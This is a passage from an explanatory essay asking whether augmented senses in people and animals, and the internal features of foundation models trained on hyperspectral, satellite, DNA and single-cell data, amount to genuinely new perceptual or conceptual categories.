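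A laboratory experiment with a similar device did find an automatic effect. Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, played a sound that seemed to come from a distant source to the north and stayed in place as the listener turned. They then trained people with a signal that exaggerated or understated each turn. Afterwards people misjudged how far they had turned even with the sound off, which showed that the training had altered their ordinary sense of rotation.

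Witzel and colleagues point out that this signal imitated the way real sounds behave when people turn their heads. The brain may have processed it with its existing mechanisms for locating sounds. The participants would then have used the signal automatically without gaining a new sensory quality, because they would have heard north as an ordinary sound coming from that direction.

### Combining a new cue with vision

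People often have several imperfect cues to the same thing, and the most precise way to use them is to average them, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the variance of the best possible combined estimate is

σ²(both) = 1 / (1/σ²(sound) + 1/σ²(vision))

Suppose that distance estimates have a variance of 4 using sound alone and 12 using vision alone. The best combination has a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3, and it gives sound three times as much weight as vision. Adults combine familiar cues, such as how big an object looks and feels, in a way that is close to the best one.

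Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, tested whether people could combine a newly learned cue with vision. Participants in virtual-reality headsets had to find a cartoon whale hiding 10 to 35 metres away. They heard a sound and its echo, and a longer gap between the two meant that the whale was further away, as with a bat's sonar. They also saw a patch of bubbles that roughly showed its position. An untrained group could not use the echoes at all, so the skill was new.

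After about two hours of training, people were more precise with both cues than with the better of the two alone. The variance of their estimates was 16% lower on average, but perfect averaging of the cues would have reduced it by a further 26%, to about 62% of the variance with the better cue alone.

The researchers then made the bubbles more informative for half of the participants and less informative for the others. All twelve adjusted their reliance on vision in the right direction, although they got no feedback on trials with both cues. They had apparently learned how reliable the echo was, rather than just memorised a response to each combination. The benefit persisted when the pitch of the sound changed, and a second experiment with vibrations on the wrist gave similar results. Some models of how the senses develop together had implied that this kind of learning would take about ten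 years of daily experience.

This is better evidence that people can make a new signal part of ordinary perception than a high score on a single task would be, but it doesn't show that they use the signal without effort. *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space*, a review that discusses the experiment, treats calibrating a new sense, weighting it correctly and making it effortless as three separate challenges. The experiment mainly addressed weighting. It also wasn't designed to produce a new concept, since the echo and the bubbles both indicated distance, which the participants already understood.

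### Implants in rats

Researchers can also send a new signal straight to an animal's brain. In 2013 a group at Duke University reported that adult rats could learn to use infrared light, which they normally can't see, through electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (Thomson, Zea and colleagues, 2017) reports that rats using a later version, with four detectors on the head, learned a four-choice task in about four days.

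When the researchers sent the infrared signals to the visual cortex instead, rats that already knew a visual version of the task typically learned the infrared one on the first day. This suggests that the infrared signal seemed something like visible light to them. But the rats may instead have reused the rules of the task without the two signals seeming alike. A test would be to reward rats for telling infrared from visible light at the same location. If they found this hard, the implant would have extended their vision rather than added a new sensory quality.

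In 2015 Hiroaki Norimoto and Yuji Ikegaya sewed shut the eyelids of 11 rats and connected a small digital compass to electrodes in the visual cortex, according to Popular Science's *Brain-Implanted Compasses Let Blind Rats Navigate A Maze*. The electrodes sent pulses to the left side of the cortex when the rat faced within 20 degrees of north, and to the right side when it faced south.

The rats searched a T-shaped maze for food, which was always in the east arm. The researchers sometimes rotated the maze so that a rat could not succeed by always turning the same way. Discover magazine reported that by the fifth day, the blind rats with compasses chose correctly about 90% of the time, much like sighted rats.

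A rat could do this without any sense of direction by learning two simple rules. When it walks north up the stem of the T, it gets a pulse on the left and has to turn right, and when it walks south, it gets a pulse on the right and has to turn left. People see white dots when researchers stimulate their visual cortex, and Norimoto himself suggested that the rats might have seen such dots too and learned to interpret their positions, according to Labroots' *three blind mice brain implant aids navigation in blind rats*.

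There is some evidence that the rats learned more than the two rules. According to Technology Networks' *Geomagnetic visual prosthesis helps blind rats find their way*, they formed a representation of their position relative to nearby objects, and it lasted after the stimulation stopped. This would be knowledge of a place, which sighted rats get by sight.

### A third photopigment

Adding a photopigment changes the eye itself, and the animal's nervous system has to use signals it did not develop to handle. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported putting the gene for a human long-wave photopigment on the X chromosome of mice, which normally have only two cone pigments. Each cell in a female uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so a female with one altered copy has the human pigment in some cones and the usual mouse pigment in others. Some of these females learned to tell apart lights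 that ordinary mice confuse.

In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues treated adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth. They used a virus to carry the gene for the missing pigment into some of the monkeys' cones. Months later, the monkeys could distinguish colours they had previously confused.

An extra type of cone helps only if the brain compares the number of photons the new cones absorb with the numbers absorbed by the other types. Surprisingly, an adult brain could make this comparison.

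The tests don't show what the animals experienced. A treated monkey that finds a red patch on a green background may see a new hue, or it may see a contrast between two colours it already knew where it used to see none. The tests also don't show whether the animals had new colour categories, because they measured only whether the animals could tell colours apart. The zebra finch experiment would be a better model for testing that, because it looked for a sharp improvement in discrimination across a colour boundary. Any boundary between red and green would be new to the monkey but familiar to most people.

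### Infrared through a lens

In 2025 Yuqian Ma, Tian Xue and colleagues described contact lenses that let people see near-infrared light. The lenses contain particles that absorb infrared and give off visible light. Wearers could detect a flashing infrared lamp and tell which direction the light came from. They could do this with their eyes closed, because near-infrared passes through the eyelids better than visible light does. Another version of the lens turned three bands of infrared into three different visible colours.

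Engineers had already tried the same principle in glasses. *Enhancing the upconversion efficiency of NaYF4:Yb,Er microparticles for infrared vision applications* describes a coating that turns 980-nanometre infrared light into green light at about 540 nanometres. A camera behind the lens photographed a letter A lit by infrared. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* describes a possible implant that turns infrared into blue light bright enough to activate neurons that have been given a light-sensitive protein.

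Each of these devices makes infrared detectable by converting it into light of an ordinary colour. An infrared lamp seen through a lens that turns infrared into green could look exactly like a green lamp. The two lamps would be metamers, although their wavelengths are hundreds of nanometres apart. The wearer could still tell them apart by taking the lenses out, since only the infrared lamp would disappear, but this would be an inference from how the device works. There is no reason to expect the wearer to see a new colour.

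Other researchers have made the eye's own cells respond to infrared. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes how Nelidova and colleagues attached tiny gold rods to heat-sensitive channels in the photoreceptors of blind mice. The rods absorb infrared and warm the channels, which activate the cell. The signals reached the visual cortex and changed the mice's behaviour. Because the signals travelled through the usual visual circuits, these mice may also have experienced infrared as ordinary light.

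### Olo

The sensitivities of the long-wave (L), middle-wave (M) and short-wave (S) cones in the human eye overlap so much that any light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both. The brain therefore never receives a signal from the M cones alone.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal by aiming a laser at individual cones. They first classified 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a participant's retina by type. Then they tracked the eye's movements and aimed about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second at the M cones only. The participant looked at a fixed point and saw, to one side of it, a small square of a colour the researchers named *olo*.

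They estimate that only about a third of the light that cones absorbed went to the intended cell. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 cones, 60 are L, 30 are M and 10 are S, and that the L and M cones are equally sensitive to the laser. The system aims one unit of light at each M cone, or 30 units in all. Ten units reach their targets, and the other 20 spread evenly over all the cones, adding 0.2 to each. Each M cone then gets about 0.53 units, roughly 2.7 times the 0.2 units that each L cone gets. This is far from stimulating M cones alone, but without aiming, each L cone would get as much light as each M cone.

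This was enough to produce a colour outside the normal human range. Five people made 222 colour matches, using olo and other colours the system could produce. The most saturated colours people normally see come from light of a single wavelength. Everyone had to add white to olo to match it to the closest of these, a blue-green, so olo was more saturated than any ordinary light of that hue. People rated olo 4 out of 4 for saturation and the single-wavelength lights 2.9 on average.

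As a control, the researchers sometimes moved each dose of light about two cones away from its target. The square then took on the normal colour of the laser. They used the same control in a harder test, where participants had to identify the angle of a red line, or the direction in which a red dot was moving, on an olo background. Participants did this reliably when the light was on target and could only guess when it was moved.

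The matching test is better evidence of a new perceptual quality than anything from the compass studies, because it does not depend on people's descriptions. If olo were only a familiar colour under a new name, people could have matched it with ordinary light. However, the novelty is modest. Participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", so they experienced it as an extreme version of a hue they knew. Three of the five also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which condition they were seeing.

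Olo gives people no new information, since no natural object or light produces it. The infrared lenses do provide new information, but only through familiar colours. New information and new sensory qualities can therefore occur separately. Olo doesn't seem to give people a new concept either, because anyone who knows about cones can understand "M cones only" without having seen the colour.

Fong and colleagues propose using the same equipment to stimulate some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth pigment. If the brain learned to use the extra signal, that person could distinguish lights that look identical to everyone else, and could say whether they saw new hues, which the monkey experiments could not show. Researchers could then ask the person to sort those lights into groups, and test whether someone with ordinary vision and a spectrometer could learn to sort them the same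 way.

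## Models trained on hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral sensor records hundreds of numbers for each patch of light, compared with three for a human eye and four for a human eye with a fourth cone pigment. It splits the light from each spot on the ground into narrow bands, often about 10 nanometres wide, and measures the brightness of each band, so every pixel contains a whole spectrum. The sensor has about 40 channels within visible light, where a camera has three, according to *Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data* (2021). Most of its bands lie in the infrared, which people cannot see. *Multispectral* sensors are more common and record around a dozen broader bands. Engineers have trained foundation models on both kinds of image, and several groups have recently examined the internals of these models.

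### What the extra bands reveal

NASA's airborne sensor AVIRIS covers wavelengths from 0.38 to 2.5 micrometres, while visible light ends at about 0.7. *A Large Airborne Survey of Earth's Visible-Infrared Spectral Dimensionality* (Thompson, Boardman and colleagues, 2017) lists materials detectable in this range, including plant pigments, minerals such as iron oxides and carbonates, and gases such as methane. Many of these leave a dip in the spectrum where they absorb light. Clay minerals, for example, have dips near 2.2 micrometres, and geologists can often identify the clay from the dip's position and shape. Water in leaves absorbs at several infrared wavelengths, so a leaf gets brighter at those wavelengths as it dries out.

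Living plants are even easier to recognise. Chlorophyll absorbs red light, but the inside of a leaf scatters near-infrared light back out, so reflectance rises steeply just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Green paint that lacks this rise can look the same as a leaf to a person, which makes the two metamers, but their spectra are easy to distinguish in the sensor's data. The sensor therefore provides new access before anyone trains a model.

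People have long built concepts from these invisible bands. The best known is the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

Here NIR and red are the fractions of near-infrared and red light that a surface reflects. A leaf that reflects 0.50 of the near-infrared and 0.05 of the red has an NDVI of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Bare soil that reflects 0.30 and 0.25 has an NDVI of 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Shade that halves both of the leaf's measurements does not change its NDVI, much as distance barely changes electric colour for an elephantnose fish. Ecologists use the index to follow crops, droughts and forest loss. People therefore reuse this concept across contexts, even though nobody can sense near-infrared light as a colour.

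### How many distinctions the bands allow

Green and Boardman describe a long debate about how much information AVIRIS's 224 bands contain. Most materials have smooth spectra, so neighbouring bands rise and fall together and partly repeat each other. One view is nevertheless that the number of bands is the only limit, because every image has more than 224 materials in it.

Mixing further reduces the number of independent numbers. Suppose that every pixel in a field is part leaf and part soil, with the reflectances above. A pixel that is half of each reflects 0.15 of the red light and 0.40 of the near-infrared. The mixture can be worked out from the red measurement alone, and the reflectance in every other band from the mixture, so hundreds of bands would contain only one independent number.

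Real scenes vary in more ways than this. Thompson and colleagues estimated how many, using 2.5 billion spectra that AVIRIS collected over California in 2013 and 2014. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the bands with new axes, ordered by how much the spectra vary along each. Features on the ground usually extend over several pixels, whereas noise changes randomly from pixel to pixel. The researchers therefore smoothed the image for each axis and counted the axes on which the smooth part was stronger than the noise.

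Natural landscapes had about 30 dimensions per scene on average, and farmland and cities about 33. Scenes that were probably open ocean had about 12. All the data together had roughly 50. Some of these dimensions come from the air, because the researchers analysed the light as it reached the aircraft, after gases and haze had altered it.

Estimates of a hyperspectral image's intrinsic dimension depend on the method. *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an Eigen-Gap Approach* (2015) compares four methods on Indian Pines, a standard AVIRIS image of farmland and forest in Indiana, and their estimates range from 14 to 26. *Deep learning denoising by dimension reduction* (2023) uses a neural network and estimates about four dimensions for the same image. Part of the difference is probably that a network can follow a curved pattern that a method based on straight axes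 counts as several dimensions.

Data with few dimensions can still contain many categories. The Indian Pines dataset contains at least 16 kinds of ground cover, and people divide the three dimensions of colour into far more than three kinds. Hyperspectral data can be grouped in many unfamiliar ways, though far fewer than the number of bands suggests.

### How the models learn

Many of these models learn by filling in missing data. In *SpectralGPT* (2023), Hong, Zhang and colleagues cut each image into small blocks, each covering a patch of ground and a few neighbouring bands. They hid 90% of the blocks and trained a network to reconstruct the image from the rest, which requires no human labels. The images came from Sentinel-2, a satellite that is multispectral rather than hyperspectral. *HyperSIGMA* (2024) describes a model with more than a billion parameters that learned from hyperspectral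 images, with one network for spatial patterns and another for spectra.

Smooth spectra can make this task too easy, because a network can guess a hidden band from the bands on either side. The method in *Towards Scalable Foundation Model for Multi-modal and Hyperspectral Geospatial Data* (2025) hides patches of ground and whole bands separately, so the network cannot fill in a hidden patch from the same spot in another band. Networks seem to learn more than smoothness, since one in *Hyperspectral Vision Transformers for Greenhouse Gas Estimations from Space* (2025) filled in missing bands more accurately than simple interpolation did.

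Ait Ali Braham, Banze and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralEarth-FM*, trained a model without reconstruction. It receives a small part of the data about a place, such as a crop from a single sensor, and has to predict the embedding that a second network produces from a fuller view. They wanted it to ignore sensor noise and atmospheric effects. As with colour categories, though, the task affects which differences matter. *HyperFM* (2026) describes a model for measuring cloud properties, which has to keep some of the atmospheric differences that SpectralEarth-FM should ignore.

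Most recent work on what such models have learned concerns two models that use multispectral and radar images instead of hyperspectral ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. TESSERA, from the University of Cambridge, learns to produce similar embeddings for a pixel from two different random samples of a year's images.

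### Comparing embeddings with known categories

AlphaEarth's embeddings contain a lot of familiar information. According to *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a probe that took a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in each embedding explained 91% of the variation in average NDVI from Landsat images and 93% of the variation in a moisture index. The best probe for the time of year when plants are greenest explained only 23%. No single number in the embedding corresponded to one physical quantity.

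Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, ran more than 130,000 tests in which a classifier had to separate one of 11 land-cover classes, such as cropland or mangroves, from all the others. Depending on the class, 2 to 12 of the embedding's 64 numbers were enough to reach 98% of the performance achieved with all 64, so the embeddings are quite redundant, like the spectra. Like any probe, these tests could not have revealed a new category.

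Clustering does not need predefined classes. *Adaptive Land Units from Earth Embeddings* (Masegosa, 2026) grouped 402 million pixels of Denmark into 1.27 million areas with similar AlphaEarth embeddings. A regular grid needed about five times as many cells to match land-use labels equally well, and about four times as many to match the declared crop of every field. The clusters largely follow human divisions, partly because farmers plant one crop in each field.

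In Senegal the match was less consistent. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) reports that built-up land formed a clear group in both models' embeddings. Groundnut and fallow fields grouped fairly well in TESSERA, while in AlphaEarth the crops spread out from a shared centre. AlphaEarth also gave less accurate crop maps, so it may just contain less information about the crops, though it might instead group these fields in some other way.

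### Features that match no known class

The closest thing to a search for new categories is a study by Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on embeddings from AlphaEarth and TESSERA. The main SAEs had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active on any pixel. They compared each feature with 14 existing maps, whose classes they combined into 20 groups such as water and cropland. A feature matched a group if its AUC for separating one of the group's classes from other pixels was at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. Low AUCs counted because a feature can mark a class by staying inactive on its pixels.

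In one SAE trained on AlphaEarth, 80% of the 672 working features matched none of the groups. The share was about 76% in an SAE whose dictionary consisted of random directions that stayed fixed during training, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that AlphaEarth represents hundreds of unknown categories.

The likely reason is that each feature is active on so few pixels. Suppose that a feature is either on or off, and that it is on for a fraction p of the pixels in a class and a fraction q of the others. Then

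AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

so p has to exceed q by at least 0.3 for the AUC to reach 0.65. Imagine a feature that is active on every larch forest and nowhere else. If larches made up a tenth of all tree cover, p would be 0.1 and q would be 0, which gives an AUC of 0.55. The feature would not match "tree cover", although any forester could name it. On average, a feature in these SAEs is active on only 1.6% of pixels, so most have little chance of matching such broad classes.

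The trained SAE did reconstruct AlphaEarth's embeddings better than the random dictionary, leaving 2.7% of their variation unexplained rather than 22%. This shows that the learned features describe the embeddings well, but not that each one corresponds to a real kind of land.

Benson and colleagues also picked out three features that respond mainly to woody vegetation. Among the 2,000 places where one feature was strongest, 80% have a tropical rainforest climate. For another feature, 91% have a subarctic or continental climate. The features may represent types of forest that the SAE found without labels, or they may mark parts of the world. Random compact groups of forest sites matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well, because climate changes gradually from place to place, and the researchers think it would take field data to tell which explanation is right. In either case, people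 already distinguish tropical forests from northern ones.

### Patterns that come from the satellites

Some patterns in embeddings come from the way satellites collect data and match nothing on the ground. Maps of embeddings from the first version of TESSERA had stripes and sharp seams, for example over London. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the seams followed the edges of satellite passes and image tiles. At one seam, the number of usable radar observations changed steeply along the same line as the embeddings. The team could predict which areas were at risk of seams from the satellites' coverage alone. The new version has no such seams in the same regions, partly because it uses all the available observations instead of a fixed number.

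Models can also add artefacts of their own. Engineers usually process large images in pieces, and pixels at the edge of a piece have less context around them. *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026) reports that this leaves visible seams between the pieces, especially over uniform areas such as water. The seams disappeared when the engineers gave every pixel a window of context centred on itself.

A seam like this could pass several tests for a new category. It is systematic, it would probably reappear if engineers retrained the model on the same data, and an ecologist could not match it to anything on the ground. The atmosphere could cause similar errors in hyperspectral models, because water vapour and haze affect many bands at once. Researchers can check for this by training probes for atmospheric quantities, as *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction*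 (2025) describes.

### Human labels in training and testing

AlphaEarth's training data included instrument measurements, a land-cover map of the United States and the text of Wikipedia articles about particular places. Its embeddings may therefore separate forest from cropland partly because the model learned the distinction from people. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues used a different land-cover map for their tests, but the two maps divide land in similar ways.

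Human labels can also influence hyperspectral models indirectly. Ait Ali Braham and colleagues had too many images of some kinds of place, so they clustered AlphaEarth's embeddings to decide which images to leave out of their training data.

Most of the tests also use categories that people defined. Brown and colleagues evaluated AlphaEarth on 15 tasks, and 13 of them used such categories, for example 24 types of Canadian crop. The other two involved estimating physical quantities: how much water evaporates from the land and plants, and how well a surface gives off heat. Some of the human categories depend on more than the light a surface reflects. A pasture and a golf course may be covered in the same grass, but they count as different land uses.

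Test scores can also determine which models engineers keep. Ball and colleagues trained 395 models and found that success at the training task hardly predicted a model's score on AlphaEarth's 15 tests, so they recommend choosing models by test score. This makes sense for people who want better maps, but it favours models that divide the land as people do and would not reward a model for a useful but unfamiliar grouping.

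### An experiment that would test for a new category

None of these studies directly tested whether a model had a new category. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs rediscovered known anatomical structures in ecological photographs without labels, but leaves the search for unknown ones to future work with specialists.

Researchers could start by training several copies of a model on hyperspectral images, without land-cover labels or text. Half the copies would learn from images taken by the German satellite EnMAP, and half from images of the same places taken by EMIT, a NASA sensor on the International Space Station. Ait Ali Braham and colleagues' dataset already includes places that more than one hyperspectral sensor has recorded. The researchers would then train an SAE on each copy and keep only the features that appeared in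 nearly all the copies and did so more consistently than features from random dictionaries. This should remove most features that depend on one sensor's orbit or noise.

Next, the researchers would test whether known variables could explain the remaining features. They would try to predict each feature from existing maps, vegetation and mineral indices, climate, location, atmospheric conditions and viewing angle, then check the predictions in regions they had held back. They would discard any feature they could predict well.

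For each remaining feature, the researchers would choose pairs of sites that matched on all the known variables but differed in that feature. Ecologists and geologists would visit both sites without knowing which was which, and measure the species, leaf chemistry and soil. The researchers would also alter the feature inside the model and see how its predictions changed, such as its prediction of a site's spectrum after a dry summer. The real sites should then differ in the same way as the predictions.

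If leaves at the sites with the feature contained more nitrogen, the feature would only be a new way to measure a known variable. A consistent difference that no existing classification uses would be good evidence of a new category. The concept would be translatable, because the field team would have learned it. If the team found no difference, the feature might be an artefact, or they might have measured the wrong things. To find out how often the method misses real categories, the researchers could leave a known tree disease off their list of variables and see whether they rediscovered it.

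## Models trained on DNA and cell data

Odd features are harder to interpret in a DNA model than in a satellite model, where an ecologist can visit the places a feature marks and look for what they have in common. A feature of a DNA model marks positions in a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical bases of DNA. Humans can't sense these bases, and even a specialist who reads a few thousand of them can rarely tell what they do. Biologists rely instead on annotations, which record what earlier researchers worked out about each stretch of DNA. Most claims about what DNA models have learned come from comparisons with annotations, so there is much more evidence about familiar concepts in these models than about unfamiliar ones.

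### Evo 2

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is the DNA model that researchers have examined most closely. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next base in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases. For safety, the team left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the model does no better than chance at completing proteins from human viruses.

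Researchers can test what Evo 2 has learned about genes by changing one base and calculating how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to the sequence. In a gene, each group of three bases, called a codon, specifies one building block of a protein, and changing the third base often makes no difference to the protein. Changes to the third base also lowered Evo 2's probabilities less than changes to the first two. Most organisms have three codons that mark the end of a protein, but some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, use only one of them. Evo 2 learned this difference in genetic code too, but it needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA to apply the ciliates' rule.

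The team and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the smaller version of Evo 2. The SAE has 32,768 features for embeddings of 4,096 numbers, with about 64 active on each base. Several features matched well-known biological structures. In animals and plants, most genes consist of exons, which the cell keeps when it makes a protein, and introns, which it cuts out. One feature was active on introns, another on the first bases of an exon, and another on an exon's last base. Other features marked DNA that codes for particular shapes in the folded protein, or became active just after a mutation that garbles the rest of a gene.

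Feature 19746 responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to a bacterium's CRISPR array, a kind of immune memory in which short pieces of viral DNA sit between identical repeats. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the viral pieces, which suggests that it relies on the repeats as a sign that viral DNA comes next, rather than on memorised viral sequences.

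Brixi and colleagues write that Evo 2 learned such features autonomously, from sequence alone. But human annotations shaped its training data. The team gave extra weight to DNA around known genes. For part of the data, they also cut genes into their annotated exons, kept 32 bases on either side of each, and joined the pieces with a special marker. A model could learn where exons end from the position of these markers. The exon features also worked on woolly mammoth DNA, which had no markers and was not in the training data, so the model can recognise exons without them. However, the training data included the African elephant, a close relative, which makes the mammoth a fairly easy test.

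### Searching for known concepts

With a language model, researchers can usually read the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents. This rarely works with strings of bases, so Brixi and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a feature to match it. They call this *contrastive feature search*. In its simplest form, it gives each feature a score:

score = mean activation inside annotated regions − mean activation outside them

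Suppose the annotated regions are prophages. A feature that averages 0.8 inside them and 0.1 outside scores 0.7. A feature that responds to bacterial DNA in general might average 2.0 inside and 1.9 outside, so it scores only 0.1 even though it is much more active.

For exons and introns, the team used a stricter version that adds up f × (4m − 3) over all the bases in a stretch of DNA, where f is the feature's activation at a base and m is 1 if the base belongs to the annotated structure and 0 otherwise. Activation inside the structure therefore adds to the score, and activation outside it subtracts three times as much. A feature with a total activation of 90 inside and 10 outside scores 60, while one with 200 inside and 80 outside scores −40.

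Like a probe, this search can find only concepts that people already have, because it misses features that match no annotation. It also always produces a best match, even a poor one, so the team checked some of its features on other stretches of DNA. The choice of layer favoured familiar concepts too. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), the researchers concentrated on layer 26 of 32 because it had the most interesting biologically relevant features on a first inspection.

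The search can also lead researchers to name a feature too narrowly. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested feature 19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active on the prophages and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its score for locating prophages was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

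Some of these errors may occur because the models group prophages with other kinds of DNA. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged as prophages but the reference annotations had not. They judged 22 to be likely prophages. Many of the others seemed to be different kinds of DNA that can move between genomes. Brixi and colleagues also saw feature 19746 respond to unannotated regions with genes for cutting and rejoining DNA. The feature may therefore represent something closer to "DNA that came from elsewhere" than "prophage". Biologists call roughly this group *mobile genetic elements*, but researchers who search only for prophages will count responses to the rest of the group as errors.

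A 2026 benchmark, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this kind of matching more systematically on annotations of the human genome. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations, and in 26 of those 42 the features had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept that the feature covers. This is good evidence that SAEs separate familiar concepts that the raw embeddings mix together. All 55 evaluations used existing concepts, so they don't show whether SAE features also capture unfamiliar ones.

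### A tree of life in the embeddings

In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2's embeddings contain the tree of life, the diagram of how species descend from common ancestors. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) explains the method and describes an attempt to repeat it. Goodfire averaged the model's embeddings over many stretches of each genome to get one embedding for each of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. It then compared the distance between two species' embeddings with their evolutionary distance, the length of the path between them along the tree's branches.

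The embeddings seemed to lie on a curved surface, so Goodfire measured distances along it. To do this, it linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and found the length of the shortest route through the links, known as the *geodesic distance*. If the shortest route from species A to species C goes through B, and each link is 1 unit long, the geodesic distance is 2, even if the straight-line distance is only 1.4.

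Geodesic distance had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Goodfire also trained a projection that reduces each embedding to a few numbers that reproduce the evolutionary distances. This raised the correlation to 0.98, even for branches of the evolutionary tree left out of the projection's training.

The replication took two people four and a half days during a training course in AI safety. They used 2,458 species and the same layer of Evo 2, and found correlations of 0.379 for geodesic distance and 0.504 for the projection. They think the most likely reason for the weaker results is the choice of species. Theirs came from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, so some parts of the tree may have had too few species to link up properly. They also had to guess the details of the method that Goodfire had not published. They tested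 the projection on the same species they had trained it on, which usually makes a result look better, so the gap between their 0.504 and the original 0.98 may understate the difference.

In the later part of Evo 2's training, Brixi and colleagues inserted labels giving each organism's full classification, from domain to species, into the bacterial genomes. The model did not have to predict these labels, and the DNA analysed in the replication did not include them. Still, closely related species had nearly identical labels, which could have led the model to treat them alike.

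A more serious objection is that the embeddings may reflect the DNA's composition, such as how often each short sequence of bases occurs. Averaging over many stretches of a genome preserves this information but mostly removes information about the order of genes. Related species tend to have similar composition, so a model that only counted short sequences would place many relatives close together without representing descent.

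*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) provides some evidence for this. DNA has two strands, on which A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so every sequence has a partner on the other strand, which is read in the opposite direction. The partner of AACG is CGTT. Raju tested whether sequences with similar embeddings still had similar embeddings after replacing each sequence with its partner. The similarities before and after the replacement had a correlation of about 0.88 for real DNA, but only 0.14 for random DNA.

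Raju then shuffled each real sequence, destroying its genes but preserving the count of each pair of neighbouring bases. The shuffled DNA recovered 97% of the difference between random and real DNA. Raju concludes that Evo 2's embeddings work like counts of short sequences.

This counts against the tree-of-life claim, because Raju also averaged embeddings over many bases, but it does not settle the question because it tests a different property. The conclusion also can't hold for everything inside Evo 2, since counts over a long stretch could not locate the last base of an exon. The right composition would also not be enough to make a working virus, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with a specially trained version of the model reproduced in bacteria.

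A more direct test would be to count short sequences in each genome, calculate the distances between species from those counts alone, and compare them with the evolutionary tree. If these distances matched the tree as well as Evo 2's embeddings do, there would be no reason to credit the model with representing descent. If the embeddings matched it much better, the model would have learned something important about evolution. Descent would still not be a new category, because biologists were already drawing such trees in the nineteenth century.

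### Features of single cells

Almost every cell in a body has the same DNA, but different genes are active in different cells. The foundation models Geneformer and scGPT each learned from records of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels themselves.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a separate SAE on every layer of both models. This produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov takes the larger number to mean that Geneformer represents at least that many biological concepts. But the total depends mainly on the design of the SAEs, whose dictionaries were four times as long as the embedding. Doubling the dictionary size would probably have produced many more features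 from the same model.

Kendiukhov labeled features by comparing the 20 genes on which each was most active with five databases of known gene groups. Suppose 5% of all genes are involved in cell division. A random set of 20 genes would include one of them on average, so a feature with eight in its top 20 would get the label "cell division". By this standard, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one known group.

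Geneformer seems to use at least some of the labelled features. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them, one at a time, the model's predictions for genes in that feature's labelled group typically changed 2.4 times as much as its predictions for other genes.

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer had learned how genes control each other. Researchers had turned down individual genes in living cells, and Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's features in treated and untreated cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 genes. Of these 100, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The feature changes matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48. When Kendiukhov retrained the SAE with cells from more tissues, the number rose to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them, so chance may explain much of the result.

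Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The test may be too strict, because the database of known targets is incomplete, and turning down a gene changed only about 2.5 features on average. Still, an unfamiliar feature that reliably picks out 20 genes may show only that those genes tend to be active in the same cells.

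### What "unannotated" means

Nearly half of Geneformer's features and more than two-thirds of scGPT's matched none of the databases. A feature went unmatched if its top 20 genes did not overlap enough with any listed group, which does not show that the models learned thousands of biological concepts that people don't have.

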